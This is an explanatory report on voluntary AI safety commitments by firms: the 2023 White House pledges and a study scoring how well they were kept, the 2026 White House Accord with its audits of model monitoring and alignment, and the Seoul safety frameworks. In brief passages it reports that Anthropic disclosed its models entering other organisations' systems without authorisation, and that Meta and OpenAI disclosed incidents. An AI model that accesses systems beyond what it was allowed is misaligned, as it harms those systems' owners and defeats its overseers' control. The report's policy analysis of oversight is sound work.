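# Voluntary AI safety commitments by firms: their record, their critics and the burden of reporting

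## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and why do firms make one?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company to follow a safety practice that no law required of it when it promised. The practice might be testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or publishing what the tests found. Google renounced work on AI weapons as early as 2018, but the current series of promises begins on 21 July 2023, when seven American firms accepted eight undertakings at the White House. Canada, the G7, Britain and South Korea, the European Union and India followed with texts of their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the newest, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the US executive branch's official term for AI in general.)

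### Four kinds of commitment

People use the phrase for four arrangements, which differ mainly in who writes the text and who may change it.

The best-known kind of voluntary commitment is a pledge to a government. Officials and firms agree on a text, and the firms that formally accept it, called signatories, appear together at an announcement. Examples include the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Accord.

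A company can also write its own safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. The company can later change this policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example of a framework. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster and policy writer Peter Wildeford listed new or revised frameworks from DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati firm G42, all from around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Pledges and frameworks overlap, since the Seoul signatories had promised a government that they would publish frameworks.

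Under a code of conduct with reporting, a firm answers set questions about what it does. For the G7's Hiroshima code, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers. Finally, a code may be tied to a law. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a firm may choose to sign the EU code of practice as a way of showing that it meets them. The duties apply whether or not it signs.

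The titles of these documents don't reliably show what kind of document they are. Canada's "code of conduct" has no questionnaire, and firms sign it much as they would a pledge. The New Delhi "commitments" of February 2026 concern data on how people use AI and tests in more languages and cultural settings, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). They have little to do with safety, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. The list of firms in the table comes from The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

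For the other rows, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the three rounds of White House signatories, and *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) gives the number of firms at Seoul. Canada's total adds the six new signatories in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) to the 40 organisations that had already signed.

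| Date | Instrument | Who asked | Who signed | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, extended September 2023 and July 2024 | White House commitments | Biden administration | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; then Apple | No monitoring mechanism, as Wang and colleagues point out |
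| September 2023 | Canada's code of conduct | Canadian government | 46 organisations by March 2025 | No designated checker |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | G7 governments | No signing; organisations choose to report | The OECD publishes answers but does not audit them |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at the summit | No common checker |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | European Commission | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only; Meta declined | The Commission's AI Office |
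| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Indian government | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Indian developers including Sarvam AI | None reported |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Trump administration | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An outside auditor that each company hires |

The arrangements in the last row are still changing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December 2026 the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of that month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

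### The terms these texts use

Most of the instruments cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Drafters have had trouble defining the term. Where *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (White House, 2023) mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excluded every model then on the market. In September 2023 the White House changed the point of comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. This mattered for the second round of signatories, because a firm well behind the leaders might never have built a model that the original wording covered.

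Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, so security promises focus on protecting them. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that senior US officials were already warning in 2023 that China might try to steal model weights.

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, such as by coaxing it to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The public usually learns the results from a system card, or model card, a document released with the model that describes its capabilities, limits and safety tests.

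Testing does not by itself oblige a company to act on the results. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 text left open how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Safety frameworks are meant to close this gap with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where its model gives someone without biological training real help towards a weapon. Red-teamers test for such help, and if their results show that the model has crossed the threshold, the company's own policy obliges it to tighten security or hold back the release. An outsider checking whether it did so would start with the system card.

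### Why firms sign

Outsiders rarely see the discussions in which a company decides to sign, so they infer its motives from the commitment's text, its timing and leaks. The obvious motive is reputation. A firm gets credit when it announces a commitment, while any work or sacrifice comes later or not at all. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the firm changes nothing. Wildeford has more trust in the reputational motive. He argues that companies know governments and the public are watching, and that backsliding can bring outrage and then regulation. He grants that this works only if people do pay attention.

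Firms also make commitments to reassure customers and staff, a narrower audience with more leverage. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories' statement that the Accord's steps would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. They had reason to offer that reassurance, because Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. For staff, the clearest case is Google's 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, which followed employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

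Firms also sign to influence later rules. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceived the Accord and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The reports rest on unnamed sources, though several of them agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed. The Accord carried no penalties and, at signing, no timetable, but it left open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". If Congress does so, the regulated firms will have written the first draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes similar access to the government's framework for vetting models, citing a source who said that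 only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it.

The least flattering motive is to put off regulation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued for this almost openly in August 2026, when he proposed a body modelled on the Motion Picture Association, which runs America's voluntary film ratings, because its standards had headed off more intrusive government action. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* places his proposal in a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary, including a mandatory 90-day review of new models that became a voluntary 30-day window after industry objected. That account may be too neat, since The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* describes the May draft, which contained the 90-day window, as already voluntary, and reports the objection as a fear that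 it would become mandatory in practice. Either way, people close to these decisions lobby on the assumption that a voluntary scheme can lead to law or replace it.

But the firms do not all want the same thing. OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the May order, while other companies pressed to cut the review to 14 days. The 2023 signatories also signed a text that described itself as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Ee and O'Brien wondered at the time whether the pledges would be a building block for regulation or a blocker. The 2026 reporting gives more support to "blocker" than the evidence available in 2023 did, but the lack of laws after a series of pledges does not prove that the pledges prevented them.

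Competition gives firms another reason to make commitments. A company that slows down to test its models may fall behind a rival that does not. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would gain if all were careful, but each has a reason to defect. Signing together eases the worry somewhat, although a rival can still withdraw. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might also calm fears that antitrust law forbids cooperation on safety. That now looks less likely. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

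### Why governments ask

A pledge can take effect quickly. Canada's public consultation opened in early August 2023, according to the OECD (2026), and the code took effect on 27 September. In Washington, the seven firms promised to start immediately, while the Biden administration was still drafting its executive order. A pledge is also easier to extend across borders than a statute. The administration consulted 20 other governments on the text of its pledge, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

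Governments also knew little about what to require. The July 2023 text describes the evaluation of models, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". A law making testing compulsory that summer would have had to specify tests that nobody had yet worked out, and most of the people able to devise them worked for the companies. Asking firms to try something and report what they did is one way for a government to learn what to require.

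A government can also obtain a pledge without the votes it would need to pass a law. The Biden White House called its pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Canada likewise offered its code as guidance until AI-specific regulation came into force, as Deeth Williams Wall's *Canada’s voluntary AI code of conduct* explains. In October 2026 Congress was still considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Biden's executive order did not outlast the change of president, but nobody undid the pledges, which had never depended on an order or a statute. A government may also ask for a pledge because it does not want a law. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves and that the Accord was morally binding.

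### The case for voluntary measures

Wildeford makes the fullest case, beginning with existing law. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire, regulators applied a 1991 statute on robocalls. They fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. Voluntary measures therefore add to laws on fraud, negligence and crime, and critics who treat a pledge as the only restraint on a company overstate the gap in the law.

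He then argues that rules written in advance often go wrong, and that a bad rule is hard to remove. He cites the US environmental review law, under which a full impact statement can take more than four or five years and has delayed clean energy projects that the law's supporters would want. If firms have already tried a practice voluntarily, legislators have evidence on whether it works and what it costs. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, add that firms free of penalties can pilot different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. This is a real advantage, because a company that fears a fine has reason to disclose as little as it legally can.

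Wildeford expects AI safety practices to develop as aviation's did. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation of the Federal Aviation Administration's formal rules. In AI, individual companies write internal policies, governments gather the companies around broad goals, and the practices that prove workable become the industry norm. Courts can then use the norm to judge whether a firm was negligent. If too many firms still ignore the norm or it proves too weak, the legislature can make it compulsory and add to it. On this view, it is a mistake to fault a pledge for lacking penalties, because penalties belong to a later stage.

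The argument is good, but it depends on two conditions that Wildeford himself doubts AI meets. Aviation developed over decades, while AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task within two or three years. Older industries could also learn from their disasters. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led directly to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a bad enough AI accident might leave nobody able to legislate. He concludes that voluntary commitments are the right place to start and that stronger measures will soon be necessary. The aviation example supports starting with voluntary commitments more than it supports delaying stronger measures. The process in aviation also ended in legislation, and a pledge that firms sign to prevent legislation is not a stage in the same process.

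### Kept, changed, safer

People who argue about whether commitments work tend to conflate three questions: whether the firm kept its promise, whether the promise changed the firm's actions, and whether those actions reduced the risk.

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will red-team each new frontier model before release, and they do. The company has kept its promise. But if it had hired the same experts for its previous model and would have hired them again anyway, the promise had no additionality, which is the part of a firm's conduct that would not have occurred without the commitment. If the experts are new but get only two days with the model, or if managers release it whatever they find, the company has changed its conduct without reducing the danger. A broken promise can also improve a firm's conduct. A firm that promises strict protection for its model weights and gets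 only halfway there may still guard them better than it would have without the promise.

Each question also needs its own evidence. A company's published documents can often show whether it kept a promise, if the promise was specific enough to check. Finding out whether the promise changed anything requires comparing the firm with its own earlier practice or with similar firms that did not sign. Wang and colleagues want signatories to report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can make this comparison. It is hardest to establish whether the risk fell, because the harms that matter most in these texts are rare or have never happened, so a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if a safeguard were useless.

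## Have firms kept their promises to the White House?

As far as outsiders can tell, firms have publicly shown that they kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, searched the public documents of all 16 signatories and found enough evidence for 53% of the items. This estimate is useful but rough, because some firms earned points for promises that did not apply to them and others got none for work they described too vaguely. The Accord of September 2026 has no such record yet, since its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, but readers can already compare its wording with the 2023 text.

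### The eight commitments of 2023

The signatories accepted a three-page document containing eight commitments. Two concern product safety, two concern security, and four are meant to earn public trust. The scores in the table are Wang and colleagues' averages across the 16 firms.

| Commitment | What each firm promised | Average score | Firms scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To test models, with its own staff and with outside experts, for risks such as weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias | 35% | 6 |
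| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with other companies and governments, and to join a forum for the purpose | 53% | 0 |
| Model-weight security | To store unreleased weights securely, limit which staff can reach them and watch for insider threats | 17% | 11 |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | To mark AI-made audio and images, and to build tools that recognise them | 92% | 1 |
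| Public reporting | To publish each model's capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | To empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to teach workers, students and citizens about AI | 35% | 5 |

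The firms said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the promises have no fixed expiry date.

The promises are limited in scope. Under the September 2023 wording, a firm had to test a new model if it was better than the firm's own best, even if it was not better than the industry's best. The promises did not cover models the firm was already selling.

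This makes it hard to decide which model to judge a firm by. Wang and colleagues chose each firm's flagship as of 31 December 2024. They included OpenAI's o1, the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3, all stronger than those firms' 2023 models. Some of the other choices are more questionable. Palantir's entry, AIP, is a software platform, not a model. Salesforce's entry, XGen, is based on a 2023 technical report, and unless Salesforce later built something stronger, the September wording may not have covered any of its models.

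### How a sentence became a score

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues had to. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and tied each indicator to an excerpt from the original text. For each of the 480 decisions (16 firms on 30 indicators), they searched the firm's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, so that each firm controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

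Two of the four researchers scored every pair separately, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes or no at random would still agree on about half of the pairs. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments didn't make clear what some phrases meant or how they applied to a particular company.

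The indicator for internal red-teaming shows how the scoring worked. The White House text asked firms to red-team their models internally and externally, in areas including "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Wang and colleagues scored internal red-teaming separately. To meet their criterion, a company had to distinguish its internal red-teaming from its external red-teaming, and the internal work had to cover at least those three areas. They then looked for documents that met the criterion.

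OpenAI got the point because the system card for o1 documents internal red-teaming in all three areas. Salesforce did not, even though it had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, because nothing it published showed which risks they covered. Adobe lost the point for the same reason. Stability AI also got a zero, because its model card mentions red-teaming but doesn't make clear whether staff or outsiders did it. Seven of the 16 firms got the point, which was worth a third of a firm's red-teaming score and a thirtieth of its total.

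The criterion is reasonable, but the researchers may not have applied it evenly. They gave Amazon the point because, they say, its staff red-team the company's AI systems by hand, including a model called Titan. They don't mention the three risk areas over which they denied Salesforce and Adobe the point, and Amazon's flagship at the time was Nova, not Titan. Another entry does record that Amazon tested for safety, security and fairness, among other things, so the point may be deserved. Still, a sceptical reader would be right to treat a difference of one or two points between firms as noise.

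### Who scored well

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7%. No other firm scored above IBM's 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Apple signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while every other firm had signed at least 15 months before it. Different versions of the paper put the average across all firms at 52%, 53% or 54%. The 53.3% in the results section of Wang and colleagues' published version matches the table of individual scores.

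The six highest-scoring firms were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten firms 40.7%. Membership itself raised a firm's score, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence that the firm shares information with other companies and belongs to a forum where members discuss risks. But those two indicators, out of 30, can account for less than seven percentage points of the gap of almost 34.

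Early signatories also did better. The seven firms that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues call this result and the one for the Forum "interconnected". They are nearly the same result, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, in line with the firms that signed later. One company is limited evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July firms' business practices fitted the commitments better, which leaves open whether the commitments changed anything.

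Even the firms that scored best missed some points. OpenAI missed points for having an insider-threat programme, describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only firms whose red-teaming covered every risk the White House had listed.

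### Model weights, and a discrepancy in the paper

Firms did worst on protecting model weights, though the published paper gives their average for that commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The appendix to the longer version explains the difference. The researchers gave Palantir all three points for the commitment, one per indicator, by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the 16 firms earned 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Without Palantir's points, the total is eight of 48, or 17%.

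The lower figure is the better one. Wang and colleagues write that 11 firms scored zero and list Palantir among them, which is true only if Palantir's default points do not count. If they do count, only ten firms score zero, and Palantir gets the only perfect score for guarding frontier models, although it has no such models.

Among the firms that scored, Anthropic was the only one whose documents indicated a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments for their models and controls on who could access the weights. Amazon and Google earned one point each. The 11 firms that did not score were Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

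These scores probably do reflect badly on some of the firms. But the commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, and Wang and colleagues scored Meta and Stability AI on models whose weights those firms release publicly, so the two had weights to protect only until release. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in full, since doing so would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one firm. Anthropic, for example, said that it had an insider-threat programme, which reveals very little about its defences.

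### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so a firm with a zero may still have acted on its promise. Nvidia and Salesforce both sell services that help customers detect insider threats, but both got a zero for insider-threat detection because neither had stated that it uses such a system to protect its own AI. Both probably have some protection.

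Other zeros reflect strict scoring. No firm got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues withheld OpenAI's point because the fund's description mentioned only the capabilities of AI, while the commitment also covered its nature, limitations and impact. They gave Microsoft no point for its series with the comedian Trevor Noah on AI and global problems because it was a one-off.

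Seven of the eight commitments did not require a firm to publish anything, so a firm could keep all seven in private and still score badly. The other one was to report publicly, so a score of zero on it comes close to showing that the firm broke its promise.

Firms averaged 64% for public reporting, but their scores varied widely across its seven indicators. They earned 86% of the available points on the four that cover a model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses. Every firm described its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to tell people what a model does in order to sell it. Firms earned only 35% on the other three indicators, which cover safety evaluations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Five of the 16 firms had published evaluations of severe risks, such as help with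 weapons, and five had published the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had done both. Amazon described its red-teaming methods but not the results.

The White House text allowed firms to withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, but a firm that did so could still have disclosed that it ran the tests. The low score on safety results is stronger evidence about whether firms kept their promises than the low score on model weights, because the firms had agreed to disclose their safety results.

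### Where the scores are too generous or too harsh

Watermarking has the highest average, 92%, but eight of the 16 firms got full marks by default. They made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark, and the researchers gave each of them all four points. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. Palantir is the extreme case, since seven of the 14 points in its appendix table are defaults, four for watermarking and three for model weights. Excluding the eight firms' watermarking defaults lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

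The firms that did make such models still averaged 84%, their best result for any commitment. Apple was the only one with no points. Many of the firms used Content Credentials, a shared technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. Firms may have done well here because, unlike "protecting children", this promise was fairly concrete and had an industry standard that gave them an accepted way to meet it.

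The score for third-party reporting, by contrast, is too low. Firms promised the White House that they would either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws. Wang and colleagues gave one point for each option, so a firm could keep its promise and still get half marks, as Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta did. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 firms kept the promise, including all seven of the original signatories, and the score rises from 34% to 50%.

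A bounty does not remove the legal risk to outside researchers, however. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that company policies on outside testing were unclear and uneven, and that researchers might hold back for fear of legal action.

In a few cases a firm could earn a point for doing much less than it had promised. The commitments required outside red-teaming of "all major public releases" within scope, but Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the firm's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers say they wanted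 a consistent minimum standard, and they doubt whether such broad commitments mean much.

Companies' own accounts don't reliably show whether they kept their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but public reporting was a separate commitment. Salesforce cited a bug bounty as evidence of compliance without specifying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic handled this better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other firms but note that the page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

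An earlier, smaller check had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. She relied only on the firms' short replies. Nobody in either exercise could inspect the companies' internal work, and the scores stop at the end of 2024, so they predate all the models that these firms now sell as their best.

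### The Accord of September 2026

The newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is much shorter, at one page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution".

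Each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which reproduces the wording. The first layer is the company's own controls, which monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend (their "alignment"). An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

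The Accord has no penalties, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the result a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories did write that they were committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

On 3 December, the signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the deadlines cover four central goals of the "nonbinding accord". CNA gives the details from the White House statement, which names SpaceX where the September reports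 named xAI.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use, and to ensure that they do not break into other systems | To announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | To form the team by 31 December 2026 |
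| External auditor | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | To hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | To "aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The quick timetable gives outsiders something to check, but it also means the first board reviews can't be very thorough. An auditor who starts at the end of December will have had a month with the company by the time its board committee is supposed to meet. The company's minimum standards are due the same day, so the directors may have to review compliance with rules the company has only just finished writing.

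### Has the Accord learned from 2023?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely the goal and what evidence would show that a firm had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each firm's business and letting the public verify what firms have done. The Accord improves on the 2023 text in some of these respects, but it is worse on public verification.

The Accord's commitments vary in precision. It is easy to check whether a company has an outside auditor, an internal team and a board committee, and the December deadlines set when these should be in place. Few of the 2023 commitments were so easy to check. The promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is also unusually firm for a document of this kind, because one confirmed break-in would show that a company had failed to keep it. The incidents that several signatories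 disclosed in 2026 make such a failure a realistic possibility.

The other requirements are looser. The controls must be "robust" and must cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, with no indication of how much monitoring is enough. The company must "empower" its internal team, a verb that also caused problems in 2023. When Wang and colleagues looked for trust and safety teams with real resources and authority, only Google and Inflection qualified. Under the same criterion, the Accord's signatories would have to show that the new team can stop or delay a release, not just that it exists.

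A more serious weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends to check its models for signs of hacking once a month, the auditor need only confirm that the monthly checks took place, even if a model could do serious damage in a week. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they judge a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write. The signatories have promised to meet and develop common standards, but until they do, and with no agreed method of testing, two companies with very different levels of protection could both pass their audits.

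The Accord's four layers also omit watermarking, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and the protection of model weights, the commitment on which firms could show the least progress in 2024. A shorter list is easier to monitor, and the 2023 commitments still nominally apply to the five Accord signatories that made them (xAI did not). But nobody in government appears to be asking about those commitments any more.

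The Accord is better targeted than the White House's 2023 commitments. Those used essentially the same text for OpenAI, which builds frontier models, and Palantir, which mostly builds software on top of other companies' models, so Palantir promised to secure model weights it didn't have. Wang and colleagues prefer the approach of a separate set of 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform. The Accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and most of its six signatories clearly do. Nvidia fits less well because it trains models but earns most of its money from chips, and it accepted the same four layers as the other signatories.

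Though well targeted, the Accord does not cover companies that haven't signed it, including Microsoft and Amazon, which came fourth and joint fifth in Wang and colleagues' scoring. It also sets no test for which models count as "frontier". An executive order on the day of the signing asked for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, Business Standard reports, but the four layers do not use that term.

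The Accord falls furthest short on public verification. The internal team and the auditor report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or even the auditor's name. The 2023 commitments at least included a promise to report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests, and most of what outsiders know about firms' compliance comes from documents of that kind. Under the scoring method Wang and colleagues applied to the 2023 commitments, a company could carry out all four layers faithfully and still get a zero, because it would have no duty to publish the evidence.

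An auditor who finds a weakness in a company's controls should not publish details that would help someone exploit it, and staff may speak more freely to an auditor who won't quote them. A company could keep this information secret and still disclose who audited it, what the auditor had access to, how many problems the auditor found and how many remain open. The Accord's signatories have not promised the six-month report that Wang and colleagues recommend, which would be due at the end of March 2027, two months after the last of the December deadlines.

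## Have firms kept the promises they made in Seoul?

Sixteen firms accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Unlike the Accord, the commitments set a deadline for publication, and each firm promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more firms joined later. Of the 20 firms, 12 have published a framework, two have published something narrower and six have published nothing. Most of the frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a firm has broken them, and there is very little independent evidence on whether firms follow them.

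### What the firms promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains eight undertakings, and the first four are the core. A firm must assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must describe how it will keep risks within the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The other four cover continued investment in this work, responsibility inside the company, and openness to the public and governments.

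The firms also reaffirmed all eight practices from the White House commitments. Seven of the 16 had never signed those commitments: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The firms in effect committed to making further commitments, and they kept a lot of control over the content. Each firm picks its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It can withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of releasing it. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. A firm that set its thresholds extremely high could therefore do much of what it promised without ever having to hold back a model.

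The last line of the text does contain one safeguard against this: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. If only the company can, the line adds little, but under the section on transparency, firms should also explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in checking that they follow their frameworks.

### Who published, and when

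METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and first proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, lists the firms that have published one in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table takes its names from that list and adds the date of each firm's first framework. An asterisk marks the four firms that joined after Seoul. The deadline for publishing a framework was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

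| Signatory | First framework | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Had one before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Had one before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Had one before Seoul, by a few days |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Met |
| Magic* | Mid-2024 | Met |
| Meta | February 2025 | Met |
| G42 | February 2025 | Met |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Met |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Met |
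| Cohere | February 2025, exact day unclear | Met, or late by days |
| xAI | Draft dated 20 February 2025; final version August 2025 | Late |
| Nvidia* | By March 2025 | Late |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | No framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | Framework for AI that runs on devices | Narrower than promised |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None | Missed |

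Nine or ten of the 20 firms met the deadline, depending on whether Cohere is counted. Nvidia's lateness is easier to excuse than xAI's because Nvidia joined after Seoul. The UK government was still adding signatories to its page of the same name (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list included xAI's draft but showed Nvidia as having published nothing.

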